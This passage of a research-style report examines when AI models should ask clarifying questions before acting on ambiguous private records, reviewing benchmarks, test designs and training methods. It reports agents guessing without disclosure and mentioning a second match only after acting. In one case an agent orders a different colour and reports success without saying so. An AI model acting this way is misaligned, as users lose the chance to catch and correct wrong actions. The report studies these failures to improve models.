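The assistant should try to ask only once. If the address book has two people called Priya and the records don't show which one the user means, the assistant should ask both of its questions in the same message: "And is this Priya from the studio, or Priya next door?" If a second message is unavoidable, it should be more specific than the first. When the user replies "the work one", for example, the assistant should ask "The signed version or the draft?" and not repeat the list. People also tend to get more specific. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that, after a first attempt to clear up a problem had failed, the probability that the next one would be an open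 request was less than 20%.

The assistant shouldn't ask for facts that it can find in the files, such as whether the services contract is signed. A question is also useless if the answer can't show which candidate the user means. In the retail experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 changes to an account after questioning whether it was the right one. None followed an answer that singled out the account, and ten followed an answer that could not have done so. Before asking, an assistant should check that different replies would lead it to different actions.

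The message should go only to the user, since a list of options can reveal private details to anyone else who sees or hears it.

### When the user does not remember

When asked whether they mean the draft or the signed contract, a user may reply, "I'm not sure, whichever one we agreed on." Rephrasing the question won't help someone who has forgotten, but "agreed on" is a new clue that suggests the signed contract. The assistant should use such clues before it asks for anything more.

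If the candidates are still unclear, the assistant can show a small image of each first page with the signature block beside it, so the user can recognise a document they couldn't describe. Matchers in the card experiment similarly helped by suggesting a detail for the director to confirm, because it is easier to judge a description than to produce one. A voice assistant can give one distinguishing detail per document, such as "One has your signature and the client's. The other still has comments in the margin."

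If the right record is missing from the list, previews don't help, and the assistant should ask for a detail that the user may still know and that it hasn't yet used in a search. "Do you remember what the work was, or who else was involved?" is better than "Can you give me more details?", which leaves the user to guess what kind of detail would help.

Priya may also know which document she needs, even if the user doesn't. The assistant could offer to ask her, "Which document do you need, and what is it for?" This question reveals nothing about the lease or the draft, but it would be sent in the user's name, so the assistant should get the user's permission first.

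If none of this works, the assistant should stop and leave the task in a useful state:

> I can't tell which contract Priya needs, so I haven't sent one. I've saved an email to her without an attachment and put links to the two services documents in this chat.

The user can finish the task in a few seconds once they remember. They also know it is still open, which matters if Priya is waiting.

### Presenting a guess

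A disclosed guess suits actions that the user can easily reverse, such as opening a file. It should name the record, give its date, explain the choice and mention the closest alternative:

> I've opened the signed services contract of 12 April because it's the final version. There is also an unsigned draft.

If the assistant gives only the document's name, the user can check whether they recognise it. Adding the reason for the guess also lets them spot a mistaken assumption, such as the assistant thinking they wanted the final version when they wanted to see earlier wording. The reason should come from evidence the assistant actually used. A gate like the one Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested, which records the evidence for each choice before acting, would make this easier than asking a model to explain itself afterwards. Mentioning the draft lets the user know what to ask for if the guess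 is wrong.

If the assistant is about to change or send something based on a guess, it also needs to say when it will act and how the user can stop it. For example, it could say, "I'll send the signed services contract to Priya at 10:15 unless you stop me." Saying "I've sent Priya the signed services contract, though there was also a draft" is too late to count as disclosing a guess, because the user can no longer stop the contract from being sent.

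Models don't reliably disclose their guesses unless told to. In Zhao and colleagues' test of reversible actions, 12 models acted despite a count of two matching records, and 11 of them told the user about the second match in at most half of those runs. Useful disclosures may have been even rarer, because a message counted as disclosure if it named both records or contained a word such as "two", "both" or "another", whether or not it explained how to undo the action.

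When a request combined a clear instruction with an ambiguous one, four of the 13 models in this test acted on the ambiguous part 21 to 44 percentage points more often if the action was reversible than if it was permanent. An undo button may therefore lead models to guess more often without making users aware of the guesses. This test didn't include the newest Claude and GPT models, which asked the user when an action was permanent. They may also be better at disclosing their guesses, but the test doesn't show this.

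Some models mentioned the second record only after acting, when it was too late to ask. In the original experiment with permanent actions, Qwen3.5-27B acted on one record in about half of its runs, even though the count showed two matches. In 63% of those runs, its final message mentioned the other match, so it had the information it needed to ask first. Developers can reduce this problem by having the software that carries out the action display the record's name, the number of other matches and an undo button, so that disclosure doesn't depend on what the model writes.

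### Whether users notice and object

Disclosing a guess protects the user from a wrong one only if they read it, recognise the mistake and say so. There is little direct evidence on how often users do this when the guess is about private records, but studies of other notices and errors give reasons for caution.

People may not take in a notice at all. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 79% of participants who had seen a notice about a chatbot's persuasive intent could recall it afterwards. The true share may be lower, because 29.5% of participants who had seen no notice of any kind said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI.

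Even fewer users may follow a link to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants clicked on the sources for an AI model's answers at a rate of 63.8% when thinking aloud in front of researchers, but only 25.8% in an online experiment. The assistant should therefore put "signed services contract, 12 April" in the message rather than behind a link labelled "source".

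Asking a question first can make people less careful about what follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received an AI model's recommendation straight away, and the others first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, for example by proposing to install the lock in two weeks when the instructions required it within one. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

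| | No questions first | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. They also felt that the assistant understood them better. Part of the effect may be due to the recommendations, which followed the preferences people had just expressed and so suited them better in other respects.

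A user who has just chosen "the signed services contract" may pay little attention to what the assistant attaches. The assistant should check that the attachment is the document it described, and should not treat the user's earlier answer as approval of the finished email. The final confirmation should also include details the assistant never asked about, such as which address it used for Priya.

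People who do notice a mistake may still let it pass. The conversation analyst Gail Jefferson, in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, describes listeners who could tell that a speaker had made an error but acknowledged the statement and moved on. Users may be less polite to software than to a friend, but Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a design guide for voice systems, warns that if a system mentions its interpretation only in passing, users may miss an error or feel "unsure how (or reluctant) to correct it". The guide recommends mentioning an interpretation in passing only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. Before an action that can't be undone, the system should ask for an explicit yes or no.

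Given these findings, users are unlikely to catch 99% of wrong attachments, the rate at which sending A after a delay became better than asking. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, even people who had answered no questions reported noticing only half of the faults. A wrong document named in one sentence is probably easier to spot than a fault in a 200-word recommendation. But with the same values as before, users would have to catch at least 69% of wrong attachments for the delayed email to be better than sending nothing.

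The assistant therefore shouldn't treat silence as approval to send an email to Priya. To save the user time, it can prepare the email with A attached, show the attachment's first page and the recipient's address, and wait for the user to press "Send". It can offer "Use the draft instead" beside that button, so that correcting the guess is as easy as accepting it.

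## Testing whether an assistant asks at the right time

To test whether an assistant asks at the right time, a developer needs requests that someone has already labeled as needing a clarifying question or not. Researchers have written such collections for questions about public information since at least 2019. When a request concerns private records, the right response depends on the user's files as well as their words, so a test has to include both.

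### Ambiguity in the words and in the records

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes what the older tests measured. Qulac (2019) tested whether a system could produce or choose a good clarifying question at one point in a conversation. AmbigQA (2020) listed several plausible readings of a single question, with an answer for each.

In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 queries, sorted the ambiguous ones into eight types, and asked five models whether each query was ambiguous. ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54.25%; guessing would have scored about 50%. The smaller models called most queries ambiguous, including clear ones. All five models are long out of date, but how the researchers labelled the queries shows why such tests don't carry over to private records.

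CLAMBER labels each query as ambiguous or clear, regardless of who asks it. Zhang and colleagues reused questions from AmbigQA, treating those with several answers as ambiguous and those with one as clear. This works for "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?", because the list of World Cups is the same for every user. It works less well for "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which they label ambiguous because it omits the mother's preferences. An assistant that can search the user's messages and purchases may already have those. Conversely, "Send Priya the signed services contract" looks complete but is ambiguous if the user has signed two services contracts.

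### Details to infer and details to ask for

*iPrefBench*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Ohio State University and Apple, also supplies records of the user's past. It simulates the phone of an invented person, Jordan Avery, with 26 apps and a log of 3,051 past events such as restaurant bookings, payments and messages. The agent reads the log and carries out 130 requests by tapping and typing on the screen. It can also ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that has the missing details and reveals them only if the agent asks.

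Every request leaves something out, and the researchers labelled each missing detail as inferable or ask-only. Of the 130 tasks, 76 have at least one ask-only detail. Where possible, the researchers gave these details values that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent would rarely succeed by accepting a default.

They measured the agents' questions in two ways:

*recall = ask-only details the agent obtained ÷ all ask-only details*

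*precision = ask-only details the agent obtained ÷ pieces of information it requested*

In "book my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the time and the number of guests are ask-only. An agent that asks "Which restaurant, and what time?" gets one of the two ask-only details, so its recall is 50%. Only one of the two details it asked for is ask-only, so its precision is also 50%.

A task counts as fully right only if the agent carried out every action and got every detail right.

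| Model | Actions completed (%) | Tasks fully right (%) | Inferable details right (%) | Ask-only details right (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 47.7 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 36.2 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
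| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6 | 31.5 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 30.0 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 26.2 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Claude Opus 5 operated the phone well, completing 91.6% of the required actions, but it got only 47.7% of the tasks fully right. On average, each task contained almost one detail that it could learn only by asking the user, yet it asked roughly one question for every three tasks. About a third of what it did request was unnecessary.

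Some agents got ask-only details right without asking. Kimi K3 was right about 39.3% of them but obtained only 15.9% from the user. The two averages weight the tasks differently, but much of the gap probably comes from guesses and default values.

Nearly all the agents' questions were specific and easy to answer, so their wording was not the problem. To see what went wrong, the researchers read the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. In some, the agent never treated a missing detail as something to decide. For example, when the user wanted a round trip but gave no dates, an agent booked the dates that the app had filled in. In others, the agent recognised the gap but guessed. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning and then decided against it.

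Agents also made substitutions without telling the user. In one task, the user wanted to reorder an insulated tumbler they had bought in cream. Cream was unavailable, and the user would have accepted black. The agent ordered one in Rose Quartz and reported that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the colour.

### What a clarification phase changes

The researchers then added a separate step before the agent used the phone. In that step, the agent had to compare the request with the log, identify what it couldn't settle, and ask the user about each item.

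| Model | Clarification phase | Tasks fully right (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 0.84 |

Both models could therefore identify most of the ask-only details when they had to look for them before starting. But judging from the figures, Claude Sonnet 5 also made about one unnecessary request per task, up from about one every seven tasks.

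Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of a correct result. If a correct result adds 1 point and a question subtracts 0.1, as before, Claude Sonnet 5's 1.13 extra questions per task subtract 0.113 points and its extra successes add 0.146. The phase is therefore slightly better even if a wrong booking does no harm, and much better if it does.

Giving the agent more history didn't solve the problem. For Qwen3.8-27B, adding the 50 most relevant events raised the share of inferable details it got right from 35% to 63%, and adding the rest of the log didn't raise it further. But its recall of ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2% with more of the log. Wikipedia passages had a similar effect on the models that Su and Cardie tested.

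*iPrefBench* leaves out two difficulties that matter for Priya's contract. The agents received the entire log, so they didn't have to search for records and risk missing one. Where the log gave weak or mixed evidence about an inferable detail, reviewers changed the data until it clearly supported one answer. The test is therefore little guide to requests like Priya's, where the files narrow the choice to A and C but don't settle it. It also didn't include Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

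### Naming the right response and carrying it out

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, August 2026) tests a related decision. Its Memory-Clarification Boundary benchmark gives a model something it learned from an earlier conversation and a later situation where that information might be useful. The model has to choose one of four responses.

| Earlier information | Later situation | Right response |
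|---|---|---|
| "I always prefer dark mode" | Setting up a new workspace | Persist: store it as a lasting preference |
| "Use APA for this report" | Writing an unrelated report | Use it once, for the original report only |
| A restaurant is open tonight | Planning a visit next month | Verify it with an outside source |
| "Make it like last time" | Several earlier items fit | Clarify with the user |

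The last two rows distinguish cases where the assistant should look something up from cases where it should ask the user. The assistant can find a restaurant's opening hours on its website, but not which earlier occasion the user meant by "last time".

The researchers ran the test in two forms. In one, the model wrote a label naming its chosen response. In the other, it called one of four tools, for storing the information, using it now, checking a source or asking the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 81% of the 70 test items when it wrote a label but in only 53% when it called a tool. For Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 63% to 16%. Gemma called the storage tool 41 times and never the tool for asking the user, although 12 items required a question. When it wrote labels, it recognised that five of those 12 required one.

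Across the four models, the label and the tool call matched on only 23% to 57% of items. The instructions for the two forms were worded differently, so the change from labels to tools may not fully explain the mismatch. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will ask just because it picks "clarify" from a list. The earlier models in the reservation experiment showed a similar gap when they reported that two records matched and then acted on one.

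The benchmark has too few questions about ambiguity to support precise conclusions. Only 12 of the main test items call for clarification, as do two of a further 36 items from real conversations. The small local models tested on that second set missed both, but with so few items, their true success rate could still be as high as about 66%. All four models in the main test are also either small or no longer current.

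Another weakness is that someone could get 80% of the items right by knowing only the type of situation each one describes and the usual response to that type. A model might therefore do well by recognising that an item concerns, say, a changing fact, without considering the details. Li and colleagues partly address this with 35 pairs of items in which different evidence calls for a different response. The same approach works well for private records, where adding a single file can make a clear request ambiguous.

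### When a right answer is only a lucky guess

If a test checks only the result, an assistant that guesses correctly can look careful. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that shop or look for tutorials on simulated websites while receiving video from the user's point of view, as smart glasses might provide. In 28 of the tasks, the user's words fit several things in view. The agent could ask which one the user meant, and the reply to its first question always resolved the ambiguity. The score depended only on whether the website ended up in the right state.

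GPT-6.1 Terra got 23 of the 28 tasks right but asked a question in only one. None of the six main models asked in more than two tasks, whether it received the video beforehand or while it worked.

The researchers then reviewed all 78 successful runs by four of the models to see what information each agent had when it chose an item.

| What the agent had when it chose | Successful runs |
|---|---|
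| An answer from the user that settled the choice | 3 |
| Other evidence that settled the choice | 3 |
| At least two plausible meanings that called for different choices | 69 |
| Unclear from the record | 3 |

These four models succeeded in 70% of their 112 runs, but only about 5% of runs were successes in which the model had first clearly established what the user meant. The other successes were not necessarily random, because the intended object may often have been the more prominent one, and a sensible guess would then be right more than half the time. Guessing may also have been reasonable, because a user can easily remove a product from a cart. But an assistant with the same habit of guessing would send contract A, be right 69% of the time, and get full marks whenever it was right.

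In the reservation experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and the other new models never acted when a search listed two matching records. In the video tasks, no list showed the agent that it had a choice, and no tool description warned that the action was permanent. Either difference could explain why agents asked so rarely in the video tasks, and the two experiments also used different models. A test should therefore include some alternatives that the search results list plainly and some that the assistant has to discover for itself.

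### Charging for questions

Scoring only the result has the opposite fault too, because it gives an assistant no reason to stop asking. Ta and colleagues' RegretBench, from July 2026, deducts the cost of the conversation:

*reward = success − cost of the assistant's text − penalties*

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the meaning the simulated user has in mind and 0 otherwise. The penalties apply, for example, to questions that couldn't distinguish between the possible meanings and to questions asked after the meaning is clear. Regret is the difference between this reward and the reward of a reference strategy, which plans its questions from a list of the possible meanings.

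| Model | Success | Questioning turns | Text cost | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 |

The two models found the right meaning equally often, but Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as many turns and asked more unhelpful questions. K2Think V2 succeeded in 74% of conversations, yet its reward was −4.24, mainly because it produced so much text.

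The simulated user's behaviour also changed the results. When Ta and colleagues made the user contradictory instead of cooperative, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.33 turns instead of 1.07, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more turns but succeeded almost as often as before.

A developer would need to change the reward before using it for private records. A wrong answer scores 0, so it is no worse than giving no answer, whereas sending Priya the wrong contract scored −9 in the earlier example. The penalty depends on how much the assistant writes and leaves out the time the user spends replying. The researchers also kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible in the wording, including many from CondAmbigQA, the collection used to test REVOIR. This was reasonable because their assistants had no records to search, but it means RegretBench can't show whether an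 assistant notices a second contract in the files.

### Giving the same task more than once

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated car with 58 tools, including navigation, a calendar and email. Fifty of the original version's 240 tasks involve ambiguity. By September, the public set had grown to 254 tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026).

In one example, a driver wants to change the destination to Paris, and several routes lead there. If the car's stored preferences show that the driver always takes the fastest route, the assistant should choose it without asking. If the car has no stored route preference, the assistant should present the routes and let the driver choose. The assistant fails if it acts too soon and gets the wrong result, or if it asks a question that the car's data could have answered.

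Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times. GPT-5, which is no longer a current model, solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% all three times, so success on about a third of them depended on the attempt. No model they tested solved even half of these tasks in all three runs, and the researchers attribute the failures mainly to premature actions. Repeated trials matter because a real user makes the request once. If an assistant asks about Priya's contract in only two of three trials, it sends something without asking in the other one.

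The two action tests also treat corrected mistakes differently. EgoUseBench ignores a mistake if the agent fixes it before the end. CAR-bench, in its ordinary tasks, counts a wrong change to the car's settings as a mistake even if the assistant reverses it, because the change could distract the driver. The stricter rule suits a test that involves sending documents, because the assistant can't undo an email by sending another.

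### A test with twin tasks

A developer can combine the best parts of these designs by writing several versions of each task, keeping the user's words the same and changing only the records.

| Version | What the files hold | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| One record | A | Send A without asking |
| Two records, unsettled | A and C | Ask, then send the document the user chooses |
| Two records, settled | A and C, plus a message in which Priya requests the signed version | Send A without asking |

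An assistant that always guesses fails the second version in some runs, and one that always asks fails the other two. Because every request appears in both clear and ambiguous versions, an assistant can't do well by learning that requests about contracts usually need a question. The third version tests whether the assistant asks whenever two files exist or only when it has no other way to choose between them.

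The test could then run as follows.

1. **Build matching records.** A should have the same name, date and content in every version. If the one-record version used "Contract.pdf" and the two-record version "Contract_final.pdf", the file name would give the assistant a clue that it might not have in real use.
2. **Vary what the lookup shows.** Run each version with a search that lists every match, one that shows the first match and a total, and one that shows only the first match. This separates a model that ignores a rival from a tool that hides it.
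3. **Vary which record is right.** In half of the unsettled runs, the user should mean A, and in the other half C. An assistant that always prefers signed documents will then be wrong half the time. The order in which the search returns the files should vary independently, since it mattered a great deal in the retail experiment.
4. **Give the simulated user the separating fact.** The user should be able to say that Priya needs the final version or wants to compare earlier wording. They should reveal this only in reply to a question that calls for it. If any question brought the full answer, as in EgoUseBench, "Can you tell me more?" would work as well as "The signed version or the draft?"
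5. **Include some difficult users.** A smaller set of runs should have users who have forgotten the separating fact or answer incorrectly. The developer should report these separately, since leaving the task unfinished may be the right outcome if the user can't choose.
6. **Use working tools in a closed environment.** The assistant should have to search, open files and send messages, with software recording the emails instead of delivering them. Having the model name the right response is not enough.
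7. **Repeat each task.** At least three runs per version would show whether the assistant behaves consistently. New requests are more informative than many repeats of the same one, because repeats can share a quirk of wording.
8. **Check the simulated user and the scoring.** The researchers behind *iPrefBench* read 89 exchanges with their simulated user and found that 86 of the replies were accurate and revealed only what the agent had asked for. They also compared an AI judge with people, who agreed on 97% of decisions about whether a task had succeeded. For a sent email, software can simply compare the attachment and the address with the right ones.

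One useful summary is the share of unsettled two-record runs in which the assistant asks, minus the share of one-record runs in which it asks. An assistant that never asks or always asks scores zero, and one that asks exactly when it should scores 100 points.

The proof described earlier implies that the difference should be close to zero for every model when the search shows only the first match. If it isn't, the developer has probably left a clue, such as a message that mentions the second contract. The developer can therefore use the score in this condition to check the test and to see how much harm an incomplete search tool can do, but it isn't a fair measure of the model's judgement.

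### Scoring the errors together

Four counts cover the main ways to fail:

- **Wrong sends:** emails with the wrong attachment or recipient, even if the assistant later sends a correction.
- **Leaks:** messages that reveal something about another record to anyone except the user, such as a note to Priya that mentions the lease. A wrong attachment already counts as a wrong send, so it doesn't count again here.
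- **Completed tasks:** runs in which the right person receives the right document and no wrong one.
- **Needless questions:** questions whose answer the assistant could have found in the records or already had from the user.

Suppose a developer runs 100 one-record tasks and their 100 unsettled twins, using a search that lists every match. The counts below are invented. Each completed task adds 1 point to the total, each wrong send subtracts 9, each leak subtracts 5, and each question subtracts 0.1, whether or not it was needed.

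| Assistant | Completed, of 200 | Wrong sends | Leaks | Needed questions | Needless questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −300.0 |
| Always asks | 192 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 163.0 |
| Looks, then asks | 195 | 1 | 3 | 98 | 4 | 160.8 |

The guesser completes 75% of the tasks, but it sends the wrong document in half of the ambiguous runs, and its total is worse than an assistant would get by doing nothing.

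The assistant that looks first is much better at deciding when to ask. It asks in 98% of the ambiguous runs and 4% of the clear ones, a difference of 94 points, compared with zero for the assistant that always asks. It also completes slightly more tasks, but its total is a little lower because in three runs it told Priya about the other contract.

That ranking depends on the penalty for a leak. Without it, the assistant that looks first would have 175.8 points, a lead of 12.8. It leaked three times, so it stays ahead only if the penalty is less than about 4.3 points per leak. People will reasonably disagree about how large the penalty should be, so a developer should publish the separate counts along with any total. The counts also show that this assistant already asks at the right time, and that the developer needs to stop it from mentioning other files in emails to Priya.

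Small samples can hide serious errors here too. An assistant with no wrong sends in 100 ambiguous runs could still have a true error rate of about 3%. With the values used here, one wrong send in 100 ambiguous runs is as bad as asking 90 questions. A developer comparing two careful assistants will therefore need many hundreds of ambiguous tasks.

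## Training models to ask when the answer matters

If a test shows that an assistant guesses too often, its developer can train it to ask. Ordinary training tends to encourage guessing, because it scores each reply before anyone knows what the reply leads to.

### Why rating single replies favours guessing

Once a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually refine it with preference data. A person or another AI model sees a conversation with two possible next replies and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

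Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request about Priya's contract. One is an email with document A attached, and the other is the question "The signed services contract, the draft or the lease?" The question looks like a delay next to an email that looks finished. A rater who gives one point for sending the right document would give the email 0.69 points on average and the question zero. If the rater waited for the user's answer and the assistant's next reply, the question would earn the full point because the assistant would then send the right document.

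Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found signs of this bias in models of that time. They took 300 conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the teacher, supporter or persuader. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. The researchers also counted follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these.

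To find the cause, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first stage, imitating example conversations, had no clear effect on how well the model's use of such steps matched people's. The second stage, DPO, made the match steadily worse. In the DPO preference data, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This difference doesn't prove that raters disliked clarifying questions, because the counts include questions like "Anything else?" and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

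Telling the model to ask more didn't fix the problem. When prompted this way, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages as a supporter, compared with 28% for humans, but the timing of its clarifying questions matched people's no better than chance. In the reservation experiment, the newest Claude and GPT models always held off on acting when they saw two matching records, so these earlier results no longer describe the best models in that setting.

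### Scoring a question by what follows it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed what the rater sees.

1. Take a question to which different people have given different answers, and treat each answer as what one user wants.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, simulate a reply from each user and let the model answer again.
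4. Rank the questions and the direct answer by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins.
5. Use the ranking as preference data for DPO.

Two users might ask for "the contract from last spring" when one means the signed version and the other means the draft. Sending the signed version satisfies only one of them, while asking "The signed version or the draft?" satisfies both. Asking "Is it for work?" does no better than sending the signed version, because both users would say yes. If both users mean the signed version, sending it satisfies as many users as asking does. The tie goes to sending it, which teaches the model not to ask needlessly.

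The researchers tested three small models on 1,960 questions, some of them ambiguous, about public facts. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well each model's answers covered the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with added single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
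| Always asks, with added scores from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, with scores from later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

All three models learned to ask better questions when trained on scores from later turns, while training on single-reply ratings helped two of them a little and slightly hurt the third. The method worked much less well for teaching models when to ask. The models in the last row asked for clarification on about 56% to 61% of the questions and lost much of the benefit. Llama 2's decisions about when to ask matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with the 52.1% expected from asking at random just as often.

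Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and include tasks such as writing documents and code. They score a whole conversation as

*reward = task success − cost of the text + rating for engagement*

The penalty rises with the length of the conversation, up to a limit of 1, and an AI judge gives the rating. The reward for each reply is the average reward of simulated conversations that continue from it. The researchers found that looking two turns ahead was a good compromise between results and computing time.

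In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences. A helpfulness judge given only the two replies rated the code higher. Considering how the conversation would continue reversed the ranking, because the code's assumptions led to a faulty program and the question led to a correct one.

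The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and had 201 people write documents with different assistants. People who used the trained model finished in 10.4% less time than those who used the original, and in 15.6% less time than those who used the original with a prompt to ask questions. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions. However, one participant complained that the trained model had asked for information they had already given.

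On a set of reading questions unlike its training tasks, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The difference between the two rates rose from 7 to 25 points, so the model became more selective. The rating for engagement may explain some of the needless questions. An engaging conversation is of little use to someone who just wants a contract sent to Priya.

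### Training only the decision to ask

The earlier figures on how many questions it takes to clarify a reference came from the shopping conversations in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's work. Their method, BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking), separates the decision to ask from the wording of the question.

In their task, a customer says something like "How highly rated is that one?" The assistant receives a list of the items the customer could mean, with each item's brand, price, rating, sizes and position in the shop. At each turn, it either asks about one of these attributes or names an item. The right item earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1, with a limit of three questions. The average reward is therefore

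*2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × average number of questions*

Training and use involve six steps.

1. **Imitate an ideal questioner.** The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the choices of a program that knows the right item and always asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining ones. This is the supervised model.
2. **Freeze that model.** From then on its weights don't change. At every turn, it writes both a question and an answer.
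3. **Track the candidates.** Ordinary software removes items that don't match the customer's replies.
4. **Choose.** A small trained addition to the model, the chooser, estimates the final reward from asking and from answering. The assistant takes the option with the higher estimate.
5. **Warm up the chooser.** In 150 practice conversations, software plays out both options at every point, and the chooser learns the difference between their results.
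6. **Practise.** The assistant goes through about 11,000 more conversations, and the rewards adjust only the chooser.

The researchers compared BACE with two other ways of learning from rewards, both of which also change the model that writes the questions. GRPO runs each conversation several times, reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average, and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. ArCHer trains a second model to judge each turn. Both started from the supervised model.

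The table shows results on 2,483 test conversations. The last two columns count only cases where the assistant asked exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner and then named the right item. "Three" also includes a few cases that three questions can't resolve.

| Method | Right item (%) | Questions per conversation | Reward | Two questions needed (%) | Three needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
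| Untrained model | 78.2 | 0.79 | 0.486 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Supervised model | 99.0 | 0.43 | 0.938 | 85.9 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 98.3 | 0.39 | 0.926 | 66.0 | 25.0 |
| ArCHer | 97.9 | 0.40 | 0.918 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| BACE | 99.2 | 0.43 | 0.940 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

GRPO and ArCHer made the supervised model slightly worse, mostly because it then answered when it should have asked one more question. BACE avoided this, but its advantage over the supervised model is tiny. Only 48 conversations needed three questions, and BACE handled 27 of them perfectly, compared with 23 for the supervised model. It also needed about 18 hours of computing on top of the 3 hours for supervised training. A better argument for BACE is that it can make up for weaker supervised training. Without the extra conversations constructed for step 1, the supervised model's reward was 0.908, and BACE raised it to 0.945.

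More than 99% of BACE's decisions follow the rule of asking while more than one candidate remains. This rule suits the rewards, since guessing between two equally likely items earns 0 on average and asking a question that settles the matter earns 0.9. A developer could write the rule directly into the software. The task also made it easy to tell whether any question was necessary, because a clear request came with a list of one item. A supervised model needed only 150 conversations to learn almost perfectly when a question was necessary, but it resolved only a third of the references that required several questions.

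### Crediting a question for the user's reply

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses separate rewards for the choice to ask and the quality of the question. The main test, PACIFIC, has questions about financial reports. For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

Their method, CIGAsk, measures a question's quality by how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the right answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

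*credit = log P(right answer, with reply) − log P(right answer, without reply)*

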